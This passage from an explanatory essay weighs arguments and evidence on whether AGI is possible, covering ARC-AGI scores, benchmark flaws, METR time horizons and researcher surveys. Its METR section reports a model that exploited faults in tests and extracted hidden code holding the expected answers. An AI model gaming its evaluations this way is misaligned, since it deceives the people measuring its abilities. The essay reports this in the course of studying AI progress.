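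A defender of the theorem could answer that ImageNet pictures have a fixed size, whereas the theorem is about how the computation needed grows with the size of the input. Guerzhoy avoids this objection with a simpler example, in which a program has to learn from examples whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. This is easy for pictures of any size, but the theorem's argument would apply in the same way.

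He traces the mistake to the word "distribution". When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, the examples come from human behaviour, but in the proof they can come from any process that a computer can imitate efficiently. The theorem shows that no fast method can learn from every such process, and researchers have known something similar since the 1980s. It doesn't show that human behaviour is among the hard ones. Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, chess players make legal moves, and people mostly speak in grammatical sentences.

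The closest thing to an answer is that the theorem covers only distributions that a computer can sample efficiently, which would include human behaviour if thought is computation. Guerzhoy says that both the paper and van Rooij herself suggest that this restriction matters. But it excludes too little, because a computer can also efficiently generate encrypted messages, or strings of nonsense that no person would say. In a later paper for psychologists, van Rooij and Guest still rely on the theorem to argue that AI systems can't realistically reach human cognition.

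Van Rooij and colleagues also say that existing systems fail to meet even the very low standard in the theorem. That is hard to believe of language models. A random string of 200 letters is almost never a sensible reply to a question, so a model that gives a sensible reply to one question in a hundred does far better than chance. Their better argument is that success with simple situations may not continue as situations become more complicated. But the theorem doesn't establish how complicated situations must be before the computation required becomes impractical, and people can also take in only so much of a situation.

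### Hard problems with easy cases

To call a problem intractable is to say that no fast method solves every case of it. Many cases may still be easy. Suppose that someone is choosing guests for a party and has to satisfy a list of conditions:

- Ann or Bob must come.
- If Bob comes, Carol must come.
- If Carol comes, Dan must come.

There are 16 possible guest lists, but we don't need to check them all. If we leave Ann out, Bob has to come, so Carol has to come, so Dan has to come, and we have a list that works. When every condition involves only two people, this method is always fast. We choose whether to invite one person and follow the consequences. If we reach a contradiction, we try the opposite choice. If that fails too, no list will work. Otherwise, we keep our choices and move on to someone we haven't decided on yet. For 1,000 people there are about 10<sup>301</sup> possible lists,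 but we never have to try more than two choices for each person.

With conditions such as "Ann, Bob or Carol must come", leaving Ann out doesn't settle whether to invite Bob or Carol, and the number of possibilities to check can double again and again. This version of the problem, called satisfiability or SAT, is NP-hard. Even so, engineers who check computer chip designs routinely solve cases with many thousands of conditions, because real designs have regularities that a good program can use. Guerzhoy uses the two-person version to argue that anyone who claims a particular case is hard has to show that it is one of the hard ones.

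Whether a case is easy often depends on the learner. The network that succeeded with ImageNet in 2012 was suited to pictures because it looked for the same small patterns, such as edges, all over the image. Researchers call such a built-in preference for some solutions over others an inductive bias. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website about language and literature, reports that van Rooij presented the theorem in a talk as a result that holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models". A good inductive bias is an additional assumption. Nobody knows whether any inductive bias would make human behaviour easy to learn, but Guerzhoy points out that nobody has proved that none would.

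Children suggest that learning human-like behavior is feasible, because they learn to behave like the people around them, partly by watching them. If thought is computation, a child's brain uses some learning method, and the theorem is supposed to cover every method. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that evolution took a very long time to give children the right biases, and that engineers don't know what those biases are. That is a reasonable argument for expecting AGI to be difficult, but the theorem doesn't establish how long it would take to find good biases.

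### What a proof of impossibility would need

In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) define an impossibility theorem as one showing that a problem cannot be solved as described in the claim. They group these theorems by cause, such as the limits of deduction, as in Gödel's theorem, of learning from finite experience, or of computing power. They found that some of the theorems rely on hidden assumptions that limit where they apply. A proof that AGI is impossible would have to avoid such assumptions in several places.

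A proof that AGI is intractable would have to define exactly what the machine must do. Guerzhoy thinks that "human-like" is too vague, and it may also be the wrong target. A chess program could fail a test of human-likeness by finding better moves than any person, but under most definitions of AGI that skill would count in its favour.

A proof that human behaviour is intractable to learn would also have to identify a property that makes it hard to learn, and show that real behaviour has that property. One candidate is that people can follow any procedure, including those whose results look random to an outsider. But Guerzhoy notes that people have little working memory and usually need pen and paper for a long procedure. If a learner sees their notes, the task may become much easier. Without the notes, the task may be impossible for a reason that has little to do with intelligence. For example,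 nobody could learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret, random key, and a machine doesn't need to do this to be as intelligent as a person.

The proof would have to cover every practical way of building the machine. Dr Ingenia has only examples of human behaviour to learn from, but engineers can also write in knowledge they already have, or let a program practise on problems where a computer can check the answers. And since any machine would have limited time and memory, the proof would need to specify how much of each is required for situations as complicated as those people deal with.

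Finally, it would have to explain why human intelligence is possible. Penrose's argument at least has the right form, because he proposes a physical process that brains could use and computers could not. He doesn't have good evidence for this process, but if brains did use it, that would explain how they could succeed where every computer fails.

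## What do present systems show?

Nobody has proved that AGI is impossible, so the abilities of existing machines are important evidence. Developers usually measure these abilities with benchmarks, but a high score means little if the model saw the answers in training, as a model trained on much of the internet easily can have. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell gives the example of GPT-4, which did extremely well on programming problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones.

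Better evidence comes from tests where memory helps little. The best known are the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which Chollet began in 2019 to test his idea that intelligence is efficiency in learning skills.

### Coloured grids

In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, each task gives the solver a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The grids in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) have up to 30 squares on each side and ten possible colours. Each task is unique and requires only very basic knowledge.

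Suppose one pair shows the outline of a red box, then the same outline filled with yellow. Another pair shows two outlines, one with a gap, and only the complete one is then filled with yellow. The new grid contains five outlines of different shapes, two with gaps. Most people would quickly see that they should fill in the other three, though nobody has told them that gaps matter.

A program can solve some puzzles like this by trying sequences of simple operations, such as "rotate" and "recolour", until one fits all the examples. With 50 operations, there are about 6 million sequences of four, which a computer can easily check, but about 39 trillion sequences of eight. The designers of ARC-AGI-2 chose tasks on which this kind of search would rarely work.

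In May 2025, OpenAI's model o3 scored 3.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. By September 2026, the company's model Astra had scored 95.0 per cent, and four other models from OpenAI and Anthropic had scored between 89 and 93, according to OpenAI's own table in *GPT-6 Astra*.

Those models can't have memorised the answers if the test puzzles were new to them. But a developer can generate thousands of similar puzzles and train a model on those. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the next version of the test, acknowledges that even a carefully made set of fixed puzzles can become vulnerable to this. Some of the rise from 3 to 95 per cent may therefore reflect practice at one type of puzzle.

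### Games without instructions

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmarks, released the third version, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls it the first major change of format since 2019. The player gets a simple turn-based game with no instructions and has to find out what the controls do, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that each game in an early preview had eight to ten levels, and that every level added something new.

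The preview ranked programs by how many levels they completed, and used the number of actions only to break ties. A program could take up to 96,000 actions in a game, which left a lot of room for trial and error. In the full version, the score depends on how many actions a program needs compared with people. To set the human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

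These are the scores on games that ARC Prize doesn't publish, using its standard set-up:

| Model | When | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026, as rescored | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring 2026 | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

The March figure comes from R&D World, and the spring scores from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The list is incomplete. For example, when Astra came out, the programmer Simon Willison noted that its competitor Claude Fable 5 had no published score.

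ARC Prize says that people can solve all the games. This means that every game is within human ability, not that a typical person would solve them all. Each participant attempted only about nine games.

### Why Astra has two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent for Astra, and OpenAI advertised the higher one. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game.

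A game can last for hundreds of turns, and the harness sends the model new requests as the game goes on. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model selects what to write in its notes, and anything it leaves out may be lost. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, which gives the model an advantage over one that has only its notes. When the record gets too long, this harness replaces earlier material with a shorter version, a process called compaction.

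OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol completed all six levels of one game with OpenAI's settings, whereas no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model works through a problem before acting:

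| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the adapter at no reasoning effort than without the adapter at maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 per cent on that same harness, which is still a very large improvement in a few months.

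Astra's two scores are useful for different purposes. The 99.9 per cent score is reasonable for comparing Astra with people, because OpenAI says that the settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3, and human players can also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and ARC Prize thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. Hendrycks and Burnell disagree similarly about whether to test a model by itself or with its tools.

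### Why a nearly perfect score isn't proof of AGI

While playing, Astra wrote itself compact notes on where objects were and how they behaved, along with plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. In a separate experiment, ARC Prize let it write and run programs. For the maze with the guards, Astra wrote one program to find a route, added others to fight and to predict the patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

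At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had wrongly expected that even a model that solved a game would need far more exploration than a person. These results are hard to explain as copying, because the games were new and the model had to discover the rules by playing. They are strong evidence against the claim that language models can only repeat or rearrange what they have read.

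ARC Prize nevertheless says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The games test a small sample of these skills. Their format is narrow, an action always has the same effect in the same situation, and each level has a definite goal. By contrast, someone starting a new job may face vague instructions, colleagues who change their minds, and no clear signal that a task is complete.

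The score also leaves out most of what Chollet's definition of intelligence covers. Counting actions measures how much experience a player needs within a game, but his formula also counts relevant knowledge the player had beforehand. A model that had practised on thousands of similar games might need very few actions in a new one, and it would get the same score as a model that needed equally few without having seen anything similar. The AI researcher Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet, and would learn better than we do after reading far less.

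The Astra run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, enough to pay for more than a hundred of the 90-minute sessions in which people tried the games. Cost matters for whether AGI is feasible in practice, although prices may fall.

### Claims that AGI has arrived

Long before Astra, Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay, which Musser describes, that the language models of the time were already AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas separates generality from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the early language models were general, though barely articulate.

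The distinction is useful, but most definitions of AGI also require a certain level of performance. The 2023 models would attempt almost any task described in words, but they did many of them badly. In the Levels framework, they count only as Emerging AGI. So the disagreement with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig is mostly about how well a general system must perform to count as AGI.

The claims of September 2026 were about a much more capable system. Franzen (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing on Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Brockman later said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived". Both men lead companies that profit from enthusiasm about AI. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither statement came with a definition,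 a test or a standard of evidence.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by whether systems outperform people at most paid work. In OpenAI's table, Astra scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test in the "professional" category, and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model uses a computer. It also scored 57.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0 per cent. These figures don't refute Brockman's claim, and even much higher scores wouldn't have established it under OpenAI's definition, because the scores don't compare Astra with workers doing the same jobs.

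### Astra and the tests proposed over the years

The AGI Society, which is connected with the field's main conference and journal, responded to Huang and Brockman by comparing Astra with tests researchers had proposed over several decades. It found no generally accepted test to use instead.

Astra has direct results on some of the recent tests, including ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath, a collection of advanced mathematics problems. It got 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath's hardest tier. For two older proposals, AGI Society cites evidence only from earlier GPT models, not from Astra. One is Turing's imitation game, and GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version of it in 2025. The other is the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to produce something that its designers cannot explain by how they designed it.

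Nobody has directly tested Astra on several other abilities that researchers have proposed as part of general intelligence. Some of the older tests require a body. In the coffee test, suggested by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine must enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Astra is software, so it would need to be connected to a robot to attempt this. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, in which machines must do the jobs that people are paid to do. This test is close to OpenAI's definition, and no set of puzzles can substitute for it.

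Gary Marcus, replying to Huang, referred to a test he had designed with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. It consists of ten very different tasks, and they would regard success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. Allowing two failures is sensible, because few people could do everything on a list of ten difficult tasks.

The AGI Society also warns against adding together the achievements of different systems. OpenAI published a proposed solution to the Navier-Stokes problem within days of the claims about Astra, but a more capable internal model had produced the solution, and Astra only helped put the proof into a form that a computer could check. If one system can prove theorems and another can drive a car, it doesn't follow that any system can do both. This matters for the Levels framework, which rates one system at a time, but less for OpenAI's charter, which refers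 to "systems" in the plural.

### Faulty tests and remembered answers

Landgrebe and Smith don't accept rising benchmark scores as evidence that machines are acquiring general abilities. Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real programming problems from open-source projects. A model has to fix each problem by changing the project's code, and succeeds if the new code passes the project's own tests. Developers usually reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set that people had checked, where the best models scored nearly 80 per cent.

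In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting these results. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed to solve, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). Some of the tests rejected code that worked. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

Remembering solutions raises a model's score, while tests that reject correct code lower it. The 82 flawed problems make up about 16 per cent of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. If the tests for all 82 rejected every correct solution except the official one, an excellent programmer who had never seen the answers would score at most 84 per cent. The audit is a good reason to distrust the scores, but it doesn't show that the models can't program.

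Landgrebe and Smith contrast these scores with the results on SWE-bench Pro, which includes code that isn't publicly available. Leading models scored only about 23 per cent on Pro when it was released, although similar models scored more than 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. They concede that Pro was designed to be harder, so remembered answers explain only part of the gap. The best reported score on Pro has since risen to 80.3 per cent, so the low initial score was not evidence of a permanent limit.

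The higher score isn't reliable either, because OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. If the tests for all of those tasks rejected correct solutions, an honest programmer could score no more than about 70 per cent. A score of 80.3 per cent would then suggest that the model had access to some of the expected answers or guessed what the faulty tests required. If some of the tests instead accept wrong solutions, the model may have received credit for incorrect code.

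Testing models on new problems helps show how much their scores depend on memory. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known weaknesses in software into working attacks. According to OpenAI, Astra scored 100 per cent and Sol 78.5 per cent. OpenAI then built a version from weaknesses from the previous three months, which the models were less likely to have read about. Astra's score fell to 39.0 per cent and Sol's to 5.5 per cent. The new problems may have been harder, so memory might not explain the whole fall. But Astra still scored about seven times as high as Sol, so its advantage did not come only from remembering old problems better.

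Companies can also improve a score by choosing what to report. Landgrebe and Smith cite a study of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two models. It found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. If ten versions are equally good and their scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. This is one form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target.

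Landgrebe and Smith have shown that some well-known scores are poor evidence for intelligence. They also maintain that machines cannot have the general abilities in question, but a faulty test can't establish that, because it leaves us not knowing what the model can do. Their criticism applies less well to ARC-AGI-3, where the games are new to the player and the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer.

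### Uneven ability

A model can do well on a sound test and still fail at something that seems easier. The Yale Review gives this example. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. How many does he have?

The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, not 185, because the five small kiwis still count. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks like this to simple problems, and all the models they tested did substantially worse. The models were from 2025 or earlier, so we can't tell from the experiment how Astra would do. But it does show that a good score on the original problems was weaker evidence of understanding arithmetic than it seemed.

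People call such a mixture of strengths and surprising weaknesses "jagged intelligence". Mitchell says that one skill can often predict ability at similar skills in people, but not in AI. Models' scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated, which researchers have interpreted as a general factor. These correlations are compatible with Mitchell's claim, because they show only that models that do better on one benchmark tend to do better on others. The best model could still solve a hard problem and then fail at an easier version of it.

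A model may also be right for the wrong reason. Mitchell describes a neural network from 2018 that classified photographs of skin lesions as harmless or cancerous with high accuracy. It was more likely to classify a lesion as cancerous if there was a ruler in the picture, because doctors often put one next to lesions that worried them. The network would be much less useful to someone photographing a lesion at home without a ruler, but its score on photographs like those it was trained on didn't reveal this.

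Hector Zenil of King's College London has a test meant to depend less on human standards. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he explains that a system has to find a compact rule that would generate some data, then use the rule to predict what comes next. For instance, "square each whole number" is a compact rule for 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and a system that has found it can continue the sequence indefinitely. Zenil's team tested models including ChatGPT and DeepSeek. The models did badly as the problems became more complicated, and some newer versions did worse than older ones. He concluded that the models were patching together things they had seen, and could do nothing new when those ran out.

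The interview appeared in June 2026, before Astra, and doesn't identify the versions. Astra's success with unfamiliar games makes Zenil's conclusion hard to accept for present systems, though Astra might still fail his test. He was also testing for superintelligence, which he defines as flawless, so a model could fall well short of that and still be as capable as a person. Zenil said language models had surprised him, and that researchers who expect general intelligence to come from more data and pattern matching were closer to being right than he had believed.

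Astra also has weaknesses. With the Standard harness, it scored 35.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 at no reasoning effort but only 17.5 per cent at low effort. A person would be unlikely to play twice as well by not stopping to think. A developer who uses such a model for important work needs to test it on tasks very close to the real ones, because success on a harder task doesn't reliably predict success on them.

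### How far a score generalises

Suppose that a tester picks 100 tasks at random from a large collection and a machine does all of them correctly. A machine that could do only 97 per cent of the collection would have about a one in twenty chance of this result, since

0.97<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.05

The tester can therefore be fairly confident that the machine can do more than 97 per cent of the tasks in that collection. But the calculation doesn't cover tasks outside the collection. If the collection contained only turn-based games, the machine might be hopeless at settling an argument between two colleagues, and the tester couldn't find out by trying another thousand games.

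Nobody has a list of all human cognitive tasks to sample at random, so testers have to rely on a variety of tasks. If a machine succeeds at many new tasks that have little in common, a general ability becomes a better explanation than a separate trick for each. Astra's results in mathematics, programming and unfamiliar games give this explanation some support. A failure can be more decisive, because a system that lacks an important human ability doesn't meet any definition that requires it.

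Newer models have already overtaken September's Astra on broad measures. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra five points above the September model and behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The index combines results from many tests, so it is better evidence of broad improvement than any single benchmark, but it still omits abilities that those tests don't measure. Artificial Analysis is also trying out a robotics test, which measures whether a language model can understand physical situations and decide how to act in them. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79, and the testers are already adding harder tasks.

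## Could present methods get there, and what do researchers expect?

Astra and the models that overtook it in November were built with much the same methods: training on text and other data, practice on problems, and tools such as web search and running programs. Critics think systems built this way lack abilities that more training won't supply. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, a panel of 24 researchers identified several such gaps in March 2025: AI systems plan badly over long periods, can't keep learning, lack humans' structured memory for events and don't properly understand physical reality.

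### Learning after training, and from little data

A language model keeps nothing from a conversation unless software saves notes for it or someone trains it further. Developers can't simply keep training the model as people use it, because many skills rely on the same connections in its network. Adjusting those connections to learn something new can damage older skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

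Notes partly solve this, as they did for Astra in the ARC-AGI-3 games, but they work better for facts than for skills. A person can't learn to play the violin just by reading a full description of how to do it.

Retraining can add skills, and companies now do it often. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. But learning this way is slow and impersonal. A model that worked in one office for a year wouldn't pick up that office's habits, as a new employee would, unless somebody retrained it on them.

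Joscha Bach's complaint about reading the whole internet applies to a model's original training. Meta trained LLaMa-3.1-405B on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. A person who took in 30,000 words a day would take in about 220 million words in twenty years, one fifty-thousandth as many.

Yann LeCun counts bytes instead. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second. That comes to about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, while 15 trillion tokens of text take up about 6 × 10<sup>13</sup>. By this measure the child has received more data than the model, nearly all of it about how things look and move. Bytes are a crude measure, since a child staring at a wall receives millions of them and learns nothing. Still, the comparison makes it less clear that children learn from little data, and it is one reason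 LeCun wants machines to learn from video.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures how well models cope with long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task.
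2. The model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success on tasks of each length.

We can write the curve as

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here t is the length of the task, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half. The horizon measures how hard a task the model can do, not how long the model works, and models usually finish much faster than people.

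*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. More recent accounts put the doubling time at about four months. The horizon would have to double seven times to grow from 16 hours to 2,000, roughly a working year. If the trend continued, that would take about four years at the slower rate and a little over two at the faster one.

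In May 2026 METR gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours", and warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. METR can estimate the length at which a model fails half the time only if it has many tasks that the model fails. Only five of its 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR's 12-hour estimate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, already had a wide confidence interval, from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

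Cheating makes the measurements even less reliable. METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Sol's estimated time horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats such attempts. METR doesn't consider either figure a reliable measure of the model's abilities.

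The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a different objection in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He argues that the main weakness of these systems is unreliability, so a measure that accepts 50 per cent success misses the point. METR also calculates an 80 per cent horizon, which was 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. If we treat the 16 hours as exact, the two horizons give a β of about 0.84. The same curve then gives a 95 per cent horizon of about half an hour and a 99 per cent horizon of about four minutes. These last two figures are extrapolations, since METR says it would need many more very short tasks to measure such high reliability, but they show how much the horizon depends on the success rate required.

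The 50 per cent figure is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which tasks it always completed could rely on it for those. The 80 per cent horizon has grown at a similar rate to the 50 per cent one, so the models have been getting more reliable as well as attempting harder work.

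### Work that no program can mark

METR's original tasks are self-contained and have answers that a program can check. Developers also prefer such tasks for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program grades the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This works well for code and mathematics, but developers can't teach a model to choose a good research topic in the same way, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

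On 20 November METR published an update that used longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress on checkable tasks is still exponential, but models do worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results give some support to Ben Goertzel's impression that Astra lacks a creative spark.

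Work inside companies is messier than METR's tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google, and finds that the companies' models can complete only much shorter tasks in real research. He also says that the length of tasks models could complete inside OpenAI with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Five months is a short period, but this is direct evidence about the work the tests are meant to represent.

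Evidence from inside Anthropic also points to faster progress. METR spent 11 weeks studying how the company uses AI in its own research, and reported on 5 November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, and its best guess was that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure from the public version of the report, so outsiders can't check it. The twofold estimate also relies on benchmark scores, which favour tasks that are easy to mark.

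Employees using Anthropic's best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive. Even if they are right, the company as a whole may speed up by much less. If 55 per cent of a company's work became 12 times faster and the rest stayed the same, the total time would fall by about half. Even if that 55 per cent took no time at all, the company would be only 2.2 times as fast as before. Further acceleration would depend on the remaining 45 per cent, which might include choosing what to study. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

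### A model of the physical world

In 2022 LeCun said that no language model, however powerful, would ever learn that an object on a table moves with the table when you push it, because nobody bothers to write this down. Within about a year, language models were correctly answering what would happen to the object. Enough of what people had written evidently implied it.

LeCun has a better argument about acting in the world. To catch a sliding cup, a robot has to predict where the cup will be in a fifth of a second, and a sentence about cups doesn't contain that information. Predicting every detail of the next video frame doesn't help either, since most details, such as leaves moving outside the window, are unpredictable and irrelevant. LeCun therefore wants systems that learn a compressed description of a scene and predict how the description will change.

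Developers have extended existing methods to robots that tidy unfamiliar homes, although the robots still get stuck on drawers. If developers build AGI by adding video, lasting memory and new ways of predicting, people may disagree about whether they used "present methods". Marcus already credits much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters, not to larger models. He sees this as support for combining neural networks with rule-based programs, which he has long recommended.

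### Computing power, data and energy

The computing power used to train the largest models grew about four- or fivefold a year until the mid-2020s, but it can't keep growing that fast for long. At a fourfold rate, it would grow about a thousandfold in another five years. If chips deliver 40 per cent more computation per unit of energy each year and training runs don't get longer, a run that now draws 100 megawatts would by then need about 19 gigawatts, more than half of Britain's average electricity use.

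Progress may continue even if growth in training compute slows. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Data may be a tighter limit than compute because the supply of human writing is finite, but developers can keep generating practice problems wherever a program can check the answers. The data shortage will be worst for tasks that need judgement.

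A human brain runs on about 20 watts and uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first twenty years. A 100-megawatt data centre uses that much in about two minutes, and a three-month training run there would use about as much as 60,000 brains do in those twenty years. The comparison makes training look less efficient than it is, because a company can run many copies of a model after training it once. But the brain shows that intelligence is possible with far less energy than engineers now use, so physics doesn't require AI to use this much energy.

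### What researchers expect

People often quote surveys of AI researchers side by side, although the researchers answered different questions. The first row below comes from AAAI (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and the second from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports the results from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. The last row comes from a poll of 103 researchers by the website Cybernews, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

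| Survey | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI, published March 2025 | How likely is it that scaling up current approaches will yield AGI? | 76% said "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Will most of the panel agree before 2100 that AGI exists? If so, when? | Median expert: 80% likely; 2050 |
| AI Impacts, answered December 2024, published September 2026 | When will there be an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people? | 2042 |
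| The same survey | When will there be an even chance that every occupation can be automated? | 2098 |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | Does AGI need a fundamental breakthrough? | 52.4% said yes |

AAAI asked about methods and gave no date, so a respondent could have thought scaling unlikely to work and still expected AGI by 2042 through some new idea. The 475 respondents also answered before the models of 2026 existed. In the Cybernews poll, 19.4 per cent thought present methods were enough and another 26.2 per cent thought they might be, but the sample was too small and the question too different from AAAI's to show that opinion has shifted.

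The Forecasting Research Institute set a demanding standard. Its AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The year 2050 applies only if the panel does come to agree that AGI exists. If we combine the two medians, the chance of agreement by 2050 is about

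0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

An even chance would come several years later, because the experts put the 75 per cent point at 2065. This estimate is rough, because medians from separate questions don't strictly combine this way. The institute also asked about the panel's opinion, and a panellist might expect AGI to arrive some time before most colleagues admit it. The institute revised an earlier report, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers pointed out that it had blurred the difference between AGI arriving and the panel believing that it had.

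AI Impacts set a standard that is in some ways higher, since it covers physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Its date is still eight years earlier, so the definitions can't explain the gap. AI Impacts told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and asked what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. It also surveyed different people.

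Respondents to the AI Impacts survey also gave answers that are hard to reconcile. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it should be possible to automate every occupation, yet the dates respondents gave for these two milestones are 56 years apart. The researchers who ran the survey say the reason for such a large gap is unclear. Some respondents may have thought of occupations as more than collections of tasks. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving a range instead of one median year. Pooling the answers to both questions from an earlier round produced a 20 per cent chance by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103.

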